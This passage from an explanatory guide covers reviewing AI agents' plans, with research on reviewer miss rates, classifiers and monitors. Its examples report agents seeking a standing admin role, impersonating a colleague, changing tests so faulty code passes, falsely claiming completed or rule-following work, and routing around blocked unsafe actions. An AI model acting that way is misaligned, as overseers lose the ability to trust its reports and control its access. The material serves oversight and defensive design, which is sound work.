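The tests show that steps 5 and 7 don't belong in the plan, but they can't show why the agent included them, because each step could have come from any of the three sources.

| | Misread request | Measurable stand-in | Goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5: delete old backups | "Free space" meant space on any storage | More gigabytes to report | Nobody can undo what the agent changes |
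| Step 7: standing role | The engineer wants the disk looked after from now on | Fewer tasks fail for lack of access | The agent keeps power it can use for something else |

Breunig reports that in November some users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. He argues that a model's proactivity can look like sabotage. Weak results might also have come from the limits Anthropic had openly placed on Fable 5.2's ability in some kinds of AI research.

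The same uncertainty applies to a plan that passes every test. A planner with its own goal would write an ordinary, useful plan whenever that served the goal or it expected someone to check. So a clean review shows that these steps are acceptable, but not what the planner is trying to achieve. Developers cannot settle that question for the reviewer either, since Anthropic says that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult. One good plan is therefore not a reason to give an agent wider access for the next job.

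The engineer rejects both steps without deciding what caused them, keeps the agent's access temporary, and reports step 7 to the colleague who manages the company's agents. A single request for a lasting role could have many causes. If the agent has made the same request in 30 of its last 40 plans, the company can at least rule out a one-off mistake and look for the cause.

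## Reviewing how the approved plan will be carried out

The corrected plan has five steps: (1) restore last night's backup to a separate server and check it, (2) try enlarging that server's disk, (3) enlarge the live disk by 50 GB, (4) measure the free space twice, a week apart, and (5) erase the restored copy.

The agent has supplied the exact commands, the colleague has approved the new permissions, and the plan has passed the perfect-execution check. The agent could still cause harm by departing from the plan, and the engineer has 30 minutes left to look for ways that could happen.

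### Why the guide words come last

The original plan produced ten deviations worth recording, but nine of them concern steps that no longer exist. A review that began with the guide words would therefore have wasted most of an hour. Bridges and Clark also tell plants to correct inaccurate procedures before reviewing them for hazards.

A corrected plan still needs this review, because a correction can create new deviations. The original plan had no command that could destroy the whole database, but the new plan has two. Restoring a backup overwrites the target database, and the last step erases a database. Both are safe only on the separate server.

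A correction can also disrupt the executor's work for reasons that have little to do with its content. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) studied 21,120 runs of a software-repair agent, using four models and eight versions of its instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. One version only added a final summary of the changes. Three models behaved much as before, but DeepSeek-R1, an older model, repeatedly produced malformed tool calls in 413 of 497 tasks. Another version had the agent run the project's existing tests first, a good programming practice. DeepSeek-V3 then repaired fewer faults, probably because the long test output distracted it.

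### What a human operator adds

When a written procedure is about 95 per cent accurate, Bridges and Clark expect people to make up for the errors. Their refinery worksheet, for example, lists as a safeguard the operators' habit of reversing two steps that are written in the wrong order. The procedure also omits a bypass valve, and the safeguard is that field operators are trained to check bypasses. The worksheet also relies on an operator hearing fluid move through a valve that should be shut.

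A machine that has only the written procedure has none of these safeguards. A reviewer who reuses an old worksheet for an AI executor should cross out every safeguard that depends on what operators know, hear or habitually do, and then judge whether the rest are enough. For the wrongly ordered steps, the only other safeguard listed is the instruction to stop the pump, which comes one step too late.

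Office procedures have similar gaps. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule requiring a manager's approval for expenses above $250. An experienced clerk knows whether an expense of exactly $250 counts and where to find the manager's ID, but the rule includes neither fact.

AI executors sometimes correct a procedure. When Liu and colleagues told agents to patch the code before reproducing the fault, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still reproduced it first. But when the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the fault less consistently than they did with no plan, and their success rates fell.

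Wrong explanations can mislead agents too. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes software repairs in which the person reporting a fault included a plausible but wrong guess about its cause, and agents frequently followed that guess. The evidence suggests that agents correct a plan when it conflicts with habits from their training, and that conflict may be unrelated to how dangerous the error is. A reviewer therefore shouldn't list an agent's ability to correct errors as a safeguard.

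Even a successful correction can be a hazard if nobody knows about it. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) describes an example from a test procedure for inspecting warehouse packages. The procedure relied on a barcode tool that gave the wrong answer in 62 of 150 cases. A model given one step at a time used the tool as instructed and scored 45 per cent. When it was given the whole procedure, it ignored the tool, read the answer from the input data and scored 57 per cent. The higher score hid the tool's fault, and in a real warehouse the same shortcut would mean that nobody had scanned the packages.

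The engineer also approved particular commands, and the perfect-execution check covered only those. If the agent replaces one to try to improve the procedure, nobody has checked the replacement, and a reviewer can't assume it is better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The model pursued the wrong goal in 76 of them, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive, or by changing a test so that faulty code would pass.

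An agent that suspects an error should therefore stop and describe it, so that the engineer can correct the plan for everyone who uses it later. This works when the problem can wait, as with a disk that will not fill up for months. If waiting is dangerous, as in a refinery that has just lost its cooling water, the reviewer has to decide in advance which corrections the executor may make without asking.

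### Guide words for an AI executor

The original guide words still apply. For example, "part of" leads a reviewer to see that the agent might enlarge the live disk but not its file system, and the operating system would then still report 40 GB free. But those words were chosen with human operators in mind, and reviewers should also have prompts for some failures characteristic of AI executors.

**Claimed** means that the agent reports a step it did not carry out. Human operators can do this too, but AI agents do it often. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it. Of the reports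 on those incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent were misleading because they either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Reports from ordinary work are better but still unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 of them against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent. Agents may also break a rule and then report that they followed it. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B did this after 12 of its 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of its 10. The reviewer should therefore ask for evidence from a source other than the agent, such as a log kept by the database.

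**Added** means the agent takes an extra step, often to get past an error message or another obstacle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up in the company chat.

The same agent then sent its question to the wrong person, an example of **elsewhere**, which means taking the right action on the wrong system, file or person. It spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent that reportedly mistook a live database for a test one in July and destroyed it made the same kind of error, with worse results.

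**Again** means that the agent repeats a step that has already taken effect. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored from a saved state can reissue a payment that already went through. Conventional software guards against this by giving each request an identifier, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. But an AI agent rewrites its request each time, so the second version may differ from the first and not be recognized as a duplicate.

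**Improved** covers the silent corrections described above.

The engineer has time for three or four steps and chooses steps 1, 3 and 5. Steps 1 and 5 involve the two dangerous commands, and the cloud provider does not let customers shrink a disk after enlarging it.

| Guide word | Deviation | What the engineer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Step 1: the agent compares a few tables and reports that the whole backup matches | A script compares every table and saves the results where the agent cannot edit them |
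| Added | Step 1: the separate server runs out of room, and the agent deletes other files to make space | After any error, the agent stops and reports it |
| Elsewhere | Step 5: the agent erases the live database | The login for restoring and erasing works only on the separate server |
| Again | Step 3: the provider's reply gets lost, and the agent adds another 50 GB | The command sets the disk to 550 GB instead of adding 50 GB, so repeating it has no effect |
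| Improved | Step 5: the agent erases the copy early, without waiting for the second measurement | The plan itself changes |

The last row shows a flaw in the plan. A full copy of the customer data would sit on the separate server for a week only because the second measurement comes before the erasure in the list. An agent would be right to erase the copy early, but the next agent might follow the plan. The engineer moves the erasure to the first day and takes the second measurement in person, so that the agent's access can also expire that day.

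The new order then has to go through the perfect-execution check again. It passes, because the company still has the live database and a backup tested in step 1.

### How accuracy falls over a long run

An agent trying to follow a correct plan may still make mistakes if the plan is long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this by removing the need to plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors.

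Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* of making no error is:

*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

A small improvement in accuracy per step allows a model to complete a much longer run without an error. At 99 per cent accuracy, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9 per cent, about 693.

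But the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the run went on. When they inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Reasoning also let models complete much longer runs. When asked to add up many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, and current ones can probably handle more. The task was also far simpler than operating real software. Small models completed every step of only 38.5 per cent of the human-written web plans described earlier.

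*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on written step-by-step arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent on 5-step procedures to 20 per cent on 95-step ones. Among models that showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89 to 28 per cent. In longer procedures, a larger share of first errors came from skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result. Seven of the models reached the correct final answer despite a wrong step in 12 to 20 per cent of examples, so a correct answer does not prove that the agent followed the procedure. The study did not test commercial frontier models, which would probably score higher.

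For a reviewer, the number of actions matters more than the number of steps. Suppose the example database has 300 tables. Step 1 is one line of the plan, but an agent that compared the tables one at a time, with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each, would have only a 74 per cent chance of making no mistakes. The engineer's script avoids this problem, and someone can read it before it runs.

Reminders may help with long tasks that don't fit in a script. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, all four models repaired more faults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes another problem that repetition guards against, where the software shortens a long session's history and drops the user's instructions.

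### When the agent changes the plan

An agent that revises its plan during a run is no longer carrying out the plan that the engineer reviewed. Revising can help, as it did for the question-answering agent in *PreFlect*, but Wang and colleagues give reasons not to rely on it. They had a language model examine 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but no retry or new plan removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often replanning succeeds.

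At a minimum, the agent should record each new plan so that someone can tell a revision from an execution error. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for an AI judge to assess separately whether an agent followed its first plan and whether it followed a revised one. But an agent can follow a revised plan perfectly even if no one approved it. There are three ways to keep more control.

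It is safer to settle the plan's commands before the agent opens any files, web pages or messages, because nothing it reads later can then add a step. This also protects against attackers, who sometimes plant instructions for agents in such material.

Schabert and Peters ran the closest test, comparing two ways to deliver a business procedure to a model. The model either received all the steps at the start or got each step from a server only after reporting on the one before. The table shows how often each model followed the procedure and how its share of correct answers changed.

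| Model | Followed it: all steps at once | Followed it: one at a time | Change in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 |

The gain for Ministral was too small to be statistically reliable. The standard for having "followed" the procedure was also lenient, since a model needed to use only half of the expected tools. When the researchers required every tool, GLM and Kimi did slightly worse when working one step at a time. Still, the method nearly eliminated correct answers that bypassed the procedure, which had made up 31 to 49 per cent of correct answers on a task that involved checking the identity of businesses.

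Releasing steps one at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run. It worked badly for procedures with many branches, where the model needed to look ahead, and accuracy on one video-classification task fell by 21.6 percentage points. A model given only the current step also cannot make up for errors elsewhere in the procedure.

**The agent can return for approval when a named condition changes.** The engineer might name four conditions: free space drops below 30 GB, the restored backup doesn't match, a billing run is due, or the agent is about to use a command that is not on the list. This allows the plan to change, but somebody has to be available to answer, and the job may stop at an awkward point, for example while a copy of the customer data is still on the separate server. It also misses any change that nobody thought to name.

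The agent must wait for the answer and not look for another way to proceed. Dantas and colleagues cite a single study in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

**Stopping when a prediction fails** can catch changes that nobody named. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for a set of simple games that come without instructions. The agent writes a program that models the game and uses it to plan several moves. A second program makes the moves one at a time, compares each resulting screen with the prediction, and stops at the first difference. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of 25 games in May 2026. The paper does not report how much of this success came from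 stopping.

The method needs a good model of the system, which can take a lot of time and money. Difficult games took up to about 48 hours, and the weekly limit on a $200 monthly subscription covered only two to eight games. Execution stops only after the action that caused the surprise, which is too late if that action erased something. The agent could also bypass the second program, because it had direct access to the game and the only safeguard was an instruction not to use that access.

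None of these methods repairs a flawed plan. Locking in a bad plan in advance ensures that the agent carries it out. A person who approves one change may never look at the rest. A prediction based on the plan will share its mistakes. At Atlassian, a check for the expected 883 deletions would have passed. The purpose of the job required each customer's site to keep working, and checking for that after each deletion would have stopped the script after the first wrong identifier. One customer would still have lost a site, and someone would still have had to correct the list.

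For the example plan, the engineer can easily use all three methods. The commands are already fixed, and the four conditions take a minute to write down. The engineer also has the predictions from the perfect-execution check. After step 3, the disk should measure 550 GB with about 90 GB free, and the database should have answered every request within five seconds. A small program will run the commands and compare the results with these predictions. The agent's login will work only through that program, so the agent cannot bypass the checks as Rodionov's agent could.

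## Choosing reviewers and measuring what they miss

The example plan got attention from an engineer, a database administrator, a model from another company and the colleague who wrote the intent statement. Few plans will get that much. A company whose agents write hundreds of plans a month has to decide who should review which ones, and to do that it needs to know how many flaws each reviewer misses.

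### How well people judge plans

People often trust a flawed plan if it looks plausible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people a simulated assistant, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that planned and carried out six everyday tasks. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked. The plans were flawed for the three tasks that people considered riskier and correct for the other three.

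Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers only those who could not edit the plans. The two ends of each range are the results for the group that approved individual actions and the group that did not.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79–89% | 72–78% |
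| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 42–44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94–97% | 89–95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6–23% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. In the currency task, the clearest case, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. The credit card plan is weaker evidence because it usually worked despite its flaw, so people who trusted it were often right.

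Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Their edits improved the currency plan a little, and 10 to 13 per cent of those participants got the right result. But on average, the edits made the repair plan and all three correct plans worse, and average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Success with the alarm dropped to between 75 and 82 per cent.

He et al. recruited their participants online and paid a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. An engineer whose own database is at risk would probably check a procedure more carefully than these participants did.

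People do better when everything they need is in front of them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, and paid them a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong. Participants judged 76 per cent of GPT-4o's plans correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

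Accuracy rose to 88 per cent when an explanation stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so the result doesn't support relying on a planner's account of its own plan. Even with the answer on the screen, people misjudged about one plan in eight. In another version, participants could ask the model to rewrite the plan from a step they chose. Their accuracy was then 69 per cent, and their trust in the planner rose, although neither change was statistically reliable. Chen and colleagues suspect people assume that revising a plan corrects its faults.

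Repetition makes reviewers less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of its plans. These are not detection rates, since most of the actions are probably harmless and users may reject a plan as a matter of taste. But many users have stopped looking at requests at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

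Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

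The testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked little. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test. The decline over a session is still a good reason to give people a few whole plans to review instead of a long series of single commands.

### How well models judge plans

A model can easily catch a clearly dangerous command. Deciding whether a plan is a good idea is harder, and the evidence on how well models do it is less encouraging.

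*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. A research proposal differs from an agent's plan, but judging either means assessing work that nobody has done yet. The benchmark contains 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77 per cent of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent.

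With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of agents.

A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted on LessWrong, an online forum, fairly objected that the test gave neither side enough time. The researchers had roughly ten minutes for each proposal, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts' opinions, which may be wrong.

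Models do better on work with a measurable result. *TasteVal* (October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat an expert baseline at designing experiments for such tasks. This suggests giving a model the checks whose answers anyone can confirm, such as whether VACUUM FULL needs more space than the disk has. Someone who knows the business is better placed to judge whether the company can spare its old customer records.

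Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. A model comparing two plans for freeing disk space might favour the one that answers the request more directly, even if it deletes customer records. The reviewer should ask what harm each plan could do before asking which is better.

A model's strictness can depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, judged research proposals that experts had also assessed. With a standard prompt, it recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt raised detection of unsound proposals to 55.6 per cent but lowered recognition of sound ones to 74.4 per cent. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

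Models can also be biased towards their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work, so a company should not ask the planner to choose between its own plan and a database administrator's.

Smyth and colleagues found that a model reviewer may not have read everything it was given. Asking the model to quote the command behind each verdict makes these gaps easier to see.

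### Reviewers who miss the same flaws

Adding a second reviewer is the obvious remedy, but how much it helps depends on what that reviewer finds among the flaws that have already slipped through:

*share missed by both = share missed by A × (1 − share of A's misses that B finds)*

If reviewers A and B each miss 30 per cent of flaws, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 per cent. If B instead finds only a quarter of the flaws A missed, together they miss 0.30 × 0.75, or 22.5 per cent, even though B still misses 30 per cent when working alone.

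Anthropic's experiment provides a real example, because its published counts show how the testers' verdicts overlapped with the classifier's.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6 per cent of these, or about 16. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to notice. Having a person review commands alongside the classifier would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

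Two models may have even more in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when their developers were different.

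The 60 per cent comes from exam-style questions, so it can't be converted into a rate of missed plan flaws. It is still a reason not to assume by default that a planner and a reviewer make independent errors, especially when they are related models. A planner's mistakes are things it failed to notice, and a closely related model is likely to overlook many of them too. For example, all the Claude models that Anthropic tested at the login screen tried to get credentials. A reviewer with the same habit might see nothing odd in a plan that asks for an administrator role.

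Using a reviewer from another developer is therefore worthwhile but not enough. It also helps to give reviewers different information, because two models from separate developers would both miss the paying customers in step 2 if neither had the billing records.

Reviewers should work separately and record their verdicts before they talk. In *TASTE*, researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53 per cent before the discussion, and 68 per cent afterwards for preferences that the researchers held strongly. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal. But a persuasive reviewer can talk a colleague out of a correct objection, so the company should keep the original verdicts, which also show how much the two reviewers' findings overlap.

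### Reviewing the reviewing tool

Software that reviews plans can also fail in harmful ways. In July, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA, which derives safety limits from the losses to be prevented, to language-model tools for hazard analysis. Their paper, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, argues that people use these tools to examine aircraft and infusion pumps but never examine the tools themselves.

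An AI analysis tool may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a requirement too vague to test, or give one model's confident verdict with no second opinion. It may also leave no record of which prompt and model produced a finding. Somebody could tamper with the description of a system to steer the tool's analysis. A sentence in a plan, such as "the security team has already approved this step", could influence the plan's reviewer in the same way.

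Two of their remedies would suit plan review. First, their software creates an empty slot for each combination of a control action and one of the four ways STPA says an action can be unsafe. The model cannot leave a slot empty without explaining why it does not apply. For the example plan, eight steps and four limits would give 32 slots. Second, a report with validation errors cannot be emailed unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding the block.

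On 20 adversarial prompts, the rules that Tetteh and colleagues wrote for the tool's analysis raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. They also had the tool analyse its own design. A strong pair of models rediscovered all eight of the rules for the machinery around the model, and a weaker pair rediscovered three. But the design already reflected those rules, so rediscovering them does not show that they are the right ones. The same eight also emerged from a second tool with a different author, which is better evidence.

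### Planting known flaws

To find out how many flaws a reviewer misses, a company can plant some and count how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic did this with its dangerous commands. For whole plans, the method works as follows:

1. Collect past plans that several people have checked thoroughly.
2. Plant one flaw in each of some plans and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Mix them all with the reviewer's ordinary work, without marking them.
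4. Count a flaw as found only if the reviewer identifies it.
5. Count every unchanged plan that the reviewer rejects as a false alarm.
6. Keep the test plans away from any agent that could carry them out.

The fourth rule matters because a reviewer may reject a plan for a reason unrelated to the planted flaw. For example, a reviewer might object to an archive's file name without noticing the missing restore test. Reviewers may know that the company plants flaws, as long as they cannot tell which plans contain them.

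Suppose a reviewer finds 28 of 40 planted flaws. The detection rate is 70 per cent, but with only 40 flaws the reviewer may have been lucky or unlucky. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.7), *n* is the number of flaws (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 55 to 82 per cent, so the reviewer could be missing between 18 and 45 per cent of such flaws.

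An overall rate can also hide a weakness, so the company should calculate separate rates for the three kinds of plan flaw. The following split of the 40 flaws is invented.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The plan selects customers by 24 weeks without a login, not 24 months | 14 of 16 | 88% | 64–97% |
| Incomplete | The plan has no restore test | 9 of 14 | 64% | 39–84% |
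| Aimed at another goal | The plan gives the agent a standing role | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |

The reviewer seems weakest on misaligned plans, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way takes about 80 flaws of one kind when the rate is near 70 per cent. Most companies can't prepare that many at once, so they should accumulate results over months. If the reviewer is a model, they should start again when its version or prompt changes.

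A reviewer who finds all 20 flaws in a test could still have a miss rate of up to about one in seven, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The next question is what the rates mean for ordinary work, where most plans may be sound. Take 1,000 plans, of which 50 are flawed, and a reviewer with a 70 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
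| Flawed plans | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound plans | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flagged plans, about 27 per cent, are flawed. People who investigate the flags will usually find nothing wrong, and they may start to dismiss them, just as users approve requests without reading them. The 870 plans that pass include 15 flawed ones. That is 1.7 per cent, down from 5 per cent before review, but it may still be too many if one of the 15 deletes a database.

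With the harsher prompt in *SoundnessBench*, the model would raise about 271 flags on the same 1,000 plans, and only 28 would be correct. With the standard prompt, it would raise no false alarms but find only about 3 of the 50 flawed plans.

Suppose the company adds a second reviewer with the same rates and stops any plan that either reviewer flags. If their errors are independent, together they find about 45 of the 50 flawed plans but also stop about 180 sound ones. If the second reviewer finds only a quarter of the flawed plans the first missed, the total is about 39. The company would then pay for a second review of every plan, and investigate more false alarms, to catch about four more flawed plans than one reviewer would.

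Planted flaws stop being a good test once the people or models being tested have learned them. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks and shared some of the successful ones to help Anthropic improve it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. Without the unseen attacks, nobody could have told whether the classifier had improved in general or had only learned to recognise Apollo's examples. A company that trains its reviewers on planted flaws should likewise keep some back for the next test.

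### Flaws nobody thought to plant

A detection rate applies only to the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to include in the test. Nobody reviewing the example plan knew that step 2 would affect paying customers until the colleague checked the billing system, so nobody would have planted that flaw before then. At Moerdijk, everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. A test of the work instructions would therefore not have included a dangerous reaction, and a reviewer could have scored 100 per cent and still approved the restart.

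The bias probably makes reviewers look better than they are, because the people who write the test often know the same things as those who take it. Planted flaws can also be easier to spot because they leave traces. If someone deletes the restore test from a good plan, a later step may still refer to its result. A plan written by a planner that never thought of the restore test would contain no such reference.

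Misaligned plans are the hardest to imitate. A person can add a standing role to a plan and see whether the reviewer objects. But a planner that was seeking the role and had learned what reviewers look for might spread the request over several steps or give it a convincing purpose. The 50 per cent in the table measures how well the reviewer finds misalignment that a person has added, so it doesn't estimate how well the reviewer would catch a planner that is trying to avoid detection.

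Real failures can fill some of the gaps. After an incident, the company can plant the same flaw in a different plan and see whether its reviewers now catch it. Someone from outside the team can also write some of the flaws, ideally a person who operates the system and knows how it can behave unexpectedly.

Another method uses no planted flaws. Two people review the same plans separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws there are in total:

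*estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both*

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are the same. B found half of A's flaws, so B probably found about half of all flaws, which gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. This works only if the two reviewers are independent. If they tend to notice the same things, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither could recognise.

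Someone also has to decide when two findings are the same. Tetteh and colleagues' first method of comparing models' findings reported complete disagreement because the models used different names for the same things. A later method that compared the words in each finding still found far fewer matches than one that compared meanings. Missed matches make the overlap look too small and the estimated total too large.

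### Rationing review by stakes and reversibility

Since no reviewer catches everything and thorough reviews take hours, a company has to spend them where they prevent the most harm. A rough rule is that a review is worth its cost when:

*chance of a flaw × chance of finding it × loss it would cause > cost of the review*

The loss from a flaw is the damage left after people have undone what they can, so it depends on how reversible the plan's actions are. Suppose 5 per cent of plans are flawed, a reviewer finds 70 per cent of the flaws, and a two-hour review costs $200. The review pays for itself if a typical flaw would cost more than 200 / (0.05 × 0.70), or about $5,700. A flaw in a plan that sorts log files into folders will rarely cost that much, because someone can move the files back, but a flaw in a plan that deletes customer records easily could.

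The formula is only a guide, since nobody knows the loss exactly and the formula doesn't account for the effects of false alarms. It should not apply to the losses an intent statement lists as unacceptable, because by definition the requester would not accept them to save review time.

A harm scale that Anthropic used could help with sorting. On it, a fully reversible action in the agent's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10. Step 4 of the original plan would score 7. Anthropic also rated how explicitly the user had asked for each action. This second measure is useful because nobody asked for the standing role in step 7.

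Three levels of review are probably enough for most companies.

| Worst plausible result | Review before the plan runs |
|---|---|
| Someone can undo it quickly and has shown that the undo works | Automatic checks only, with a full review of a few plans chosen at random |
| Someone can undo it, but customers would notice or the repair would be expensive | A model from another developer looks for harm, and a person judges its objections |
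| Nobody can undo it, or it could cause an unacceptable loss | Two people review the whole plan separately against an intent statement, with a model as an extra searcher |

The planner should not choose the level of review, because a planner that overlooks a danger will also underestimate how much review the plan needs. A simple program can assign a plan to a higher level if its commands delete data, grant access, spend money or send anything outside the company. The program should add up the effects of related plans. Otherwise, an agent could split a large deletion into a hundred small ones that each get only automatic checks.

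Suppose that, of 1,000 plans a month, 900 belong at the lowest level, 80 at the middle and 20 at the highest. If a full review takes one person two hours, having two people review each of the 20 highest-level plans takes 80 hours. Spending half an hour on each of the 80 middle-level plans takes 40 hours, and having one person fully review 20 of the lowest-level plans takes another 40. The total is 160 hours, compared with 2,000 for one person to fully review every plan.

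The random reviews show whether the sorting works. If the 20 reviews in one month find no flaws, as many as 14 per cent of the lowest-level plans could still have flaws that a review would catch. After three months and 60 clean reviews, that limit falls to about 5 per cent. If a random review finds a plan that could have done permanent damage, the company should correct the sorting program as well as the plan.

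It is debatable whether people should make the final decision at the highest level. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, although its testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. But those testers saw one command at a time in a long series, and nobody had told them to look for danger. The engineer has two hours to review a single plan, with a written list of limits. Nobody has measured how much better that works, but the company could do so by planting flaws in some of the plans it sends for high-level review.

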